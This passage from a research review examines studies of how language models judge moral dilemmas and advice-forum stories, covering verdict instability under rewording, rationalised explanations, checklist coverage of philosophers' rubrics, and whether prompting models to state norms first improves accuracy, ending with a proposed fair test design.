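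The researchers conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they varied. But the rows of the table aren't directly comparable. The protocol tests used equal numbers of stories from four verdicts, while 55.6% of the verdicts on the full set were "other wrong", the most stable verdict. The protocol sample therefore had more borderline stories, which would raise the rate of change in any test. The 55% figure also depends on a language model that translated free-form advice into verdicts. When two people tried the same task, they agreed on only 66% of the labels.

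Even so, the models blamed the narrator alone less often when they received just the story (9.2% of cases) than under the usual prompt (38.2%), and 21.0% of the story-only answers contained no verdict.

Verdicts were least stable in contested cases. Rewriting changed 8.9% of "other wrong" verdicts but a much larger share of "nobody wrong" verdicts (the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0%). Models built for longer reasoning (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) were also unstable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts on the protocol sample. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more stable.

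### Whether the reasons follow the verdict

In one story, a narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine has often left her severely anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. After one rewrite replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. In their new explanations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the narrator as "paternalistic" and DeepSeek V3 cited a failure to respect the girlfriend's autonomy.

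Autonomy is a sensible norm to cite, but it applied equally to the original story. If autonomy alone had decided the second verdict, it should have counted against the narrator the first time too. GPT-5.2's explanation for its choice between four men and four women had the same flaw.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are rationalisations that depend on the verdict. Their large-scale evidence for this is weaker than the example. They counted words that express confidence, such as "clearly", and subtracted words that express doubt, such as "perhaps". Third-person retelling raised the balance by 0.082 per 100 words, or less than one extra confident word in every thousand. That is a slight change of tone, and it doesn't tell us whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

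An earlier study by the same researchers, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), looked at the content of the reasons. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 contested forum stories, and another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. In two-model debates that began with disagreement, the overlap between the values in the models' explanations grew by 30% to 60% if the models eventually agreed on a verdict, but by only 6% to 17% if they didn't.

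When models debate, their reasons and verdicts tend to change together. This could mean that good arguments changed a model's verdict, or that a model that conformed to the other's verdict also copied its reasons. GPT-4.1's behaviour makes the second explanation plausible in some cases. It revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of debates when both models answered at the same time. When they took turns, it conformed strongly to other models' earlier verdicts.

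Listing norms first might make a model's verdicts more consistent, because a norm about respecting a partner's choices applies no matter who tells the story. But the model would generate the list from the same wording that sways its verdict, so the list could also change with the wording.

### Whether models know which considerations matter

Unstable verdicts could arise because a model lacks information about what is morally relevant, or because it applies that information unevenly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue against the first explanation. They re-examined MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models' ordinary answers cover only about 60% to 75% of these points, and the benchmark's creators took this as a sign of limited moral reasoning.

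Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task instead, which was to write the checklist. On 100 dilemmas, the coverage was much higher.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist | Covered by its ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |

This is good evidence that the models can name most of the relevant considerations. Oddly, though, the tiny Llama model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing standard considerations is easy or the automated judge was lenient about what counted as covering a point.

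The models also listed 2.26 times as many unique points (those missing from the other group's checklists) as the philosophers did. About four-fifths of that surplus concerns framing, practical wisdom and uncertainty, and includes points such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more unique points on consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878).

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of them broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. But a more general point is usually easier to satisfy, so some rise was almost guaranteed. The new checklists also barely separate strong models from weak ones, with Gemma 3 4B scoring 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 90.2.

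Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has scored human answers on the same dilemmas, so a score of 60% could be above or below human level. This is a strong objection to the pessimistic reading and equally to a confident optimistic one. They also believe their results support the claim that models can weigh conflicting considerations, but the evidence for that is thin because a checklist names considerations without weighing them.

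The gap between the two columns is the best argument for adding a norm step to a recent model. GPT-5.4's answers left out many points that it could have listed, so asking for the list first might bring those points into the verdict. Zhu and Lazar measured the checklists and the answers separately, so they did not test this.

### Details that should change a verdict

Some details ought to change a model's verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added three kinds of detail to 302 dilemmas about breaking one of Gert's moral rules, which Delphi's hybrid also uses. The added details were the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. An example of the last kind is smuggling illegal medicine for your own child instead of a stranger.

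Nearly all of the 22 models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in those that didn't.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. A close relationship shifted people's judgements most (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). The models' average order was the reverse. A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to the details as they did. For example, GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for relationships had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs, a figure that is very imprecise with so few dilemmas. This still matters for testing a norm step, because a model can have a good average score on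 fixed cases and yet tend to respond to the wrong details.

Fixed labels can hide differences too. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, gave models 3,023 listeners' dilemmas from a Danish radio programme and asked for advice in an ordinary conversational way. They then compared the advice with what the programme's guest panels had recommended. One language model extracted the actions that each side advised or discouraged, and another matched equivalent actions. The comparison uses two measures:

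$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{A}{S_{\text{model}} + S_{\text{panel}}}, \qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{A}{A + C}$$

Here *A* is the number of matched actions on which the two sides agree, *C* is the number on which they conflict, and each *S* is the number of actions one side mentions. Averaging the two measures gave 0.568 for Mistral Small 3.2, 0.522 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.521 for GPT-5, 0.516 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.484 for the Danish model Odin Large.

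These scores are easy to misread. If both sides gave the same five recommendations, stated agreement would be 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, so the average could reach only 0.75. Each extra suggestion that the panel didn't make also lowers the score. Mistral Small tended to give shorter and vaguer advice than the larger Mistral Large 3, which may explain part of its lead. Kostiuk and colleagues haven't compared the final scores with people's judgements of agreement, and they note that guests on a public broadcast may avoid controversial opinions. But the method could be used to test whether a norm step improves advice, which no test with two or five labels can do.

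### Asking for norms or values first

Developers can add something like a norm step to a general model just by changing the prompt, as MoralCoT and ClarityCoT do. Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) tested an early example for forum stories, *SocialGaze*, on GPT-3.5 and three small open models. They prompted each model to summarise the story, describe the narrator's relevant actions, then describe the other people's actions, and finally give a verdict, but never to state a norm.

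In one story, a parent who is vomiting blood walks to hospital with two small children and refuses to push a stranger's wheelchair across the street. With a direct prompt, GPT-3.5's answer blamed the parent for lacking empathy. With SocialGaze, its answer identified the emergency and judged the parent not to be at fault.

SocialGaze raised GPT-3.5's macro-F1 from 51.8 to 63.0 on 1,500 stories with a clear majority verdict. The other models gained 0.9 to 6.3 points. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement came from blaming narrators less often. SocialGaze reduced the share of stories in which it blamed them from 51% to 24%, compared with 16% for the forum. Its average recall across the two labels hardly changed (64.9 to 65.8), so it became less harsh without getting much better at telling guilty narrators from innocent ones. It also remained biased against male narrators, blaming them in 27.9% of stories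 about couples and female narrators in 20.2%, although the stories were otherwise identical.

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) compared four prompts, one of which mentions values. They tested 12 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Phi-4. The first prompt asked only for a label, and the second asked for reasoning before the label. The third added a standard list of ten human values, along with care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and relationships. The fourth asked the model to reason from first principles, meaning basic premises and definitions. Averaging their results over the 12 models gives these accuracies.

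| Prompt | Value Kaleidoscope | UniMoral | MoralExceptQA | ETHICS (duties) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 68.5% | 63.8% | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning, then label | 72.4% | 65.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Values and care ethics | 73.0% | 67.0% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| First principles | 73.8% | 69.3% | 67.2% | 67.7% |

The researchers estimated that reasoning added 3.6 points to the label-only score, the values prompt added 3.7 and first principles added 7.3. The values therefore added almost nothing beyond the benefit of reasoning before answering. On the questions about duties, eight of the 12 models did worse with the values prompt than with plain reasoning, and four did worse than with no reasoning. Phi-4, for example, scored 59.5% with the label-only prompt, 63.3% with reasoning and 56.4% with values. A prompt about empathy and relationships may be a bad fit for questions about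 duties, and a norm written for the particular case might have helped.

Even the larger gain from first principles should be read with some caution. Chakraborty and colleagues chose that prompt from six reasoning strategies, and the values prompt from 32 combinations, by testing two of the models on the same four datasets, which slightly favours both prompts. On MoralExceptQA, the average model with the label-only prompt did worse than a program that always answers "no" (60.8%). The researchers also describe a case in which the model answered correctly with the two simpler prompts but incorrectly with both structured ones, apparently because it applied abstract principles too rigidly.

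Results for stronger models are mixed. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. On short questions from ETHICS, neither the values prompt nor the first-principles prompt ranked in the top three for any model, but simply asking the question did for Claude (94%) and Gemini (93%).

Structured prompts had more of an advantage on the longer stories in Scruples. The values prompt was among the top three for GPT-4.1 (56%) and Claude (61%), and the first-principles prompt was among the top three for every model except GPT-4.1. Plain questions were not in the top three for any model. But the best prompt for Claude (66%) and Gemini (60%) contained five worked examples with brief reasoning. Those examples came from Scruples, so they could have taught the models how this forum votes, which a list of values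 can't do.

### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the norms. Asking for norms also makes a model write more, process the story more closely and give its verdict later, and any of these could help. A fair test would give one current model the same stories with at least five different prompts.

| Prompt | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict only | Sets the baseline |
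| Free reasoning, then verdict | Measures the benefit of writing before answering |
| The model's own norms, then verdict | Measures the norm step |
| Norms from an unrelated story, then verdict | Checks whether the content of the norms matters |
| Norms written by people, then verdict | Separates bad norms from bad weighing |

The free reasoning should be about as long as the list of norms. The stories should be long, and many should be contested, with full vote counts so that researchers can score predictions of the split as well as the majority. The stories should be newer than the model's training data, which rules out the Scruples stories from 2018 and 2019. Researchers should run each prompt several times and retell the stories from other viewpoints to measure whether the norms make the verdicts more consistent. An erasure test on the cited norms would then show whether the verdicts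 depend on them.

If one prompt is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the stories, the test would also need about 4,000 stories to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain in accuracy.

Nobody appears to have run such a test. Thomas and colleagues came closest, using four strong models, fixed prompts and real forum stories. However, they took only one answer per question and did not compare their norms with unrelated or human-written ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewriting method could produce the retellings, though their stories from early 2025 may already be in the training data of newer models.
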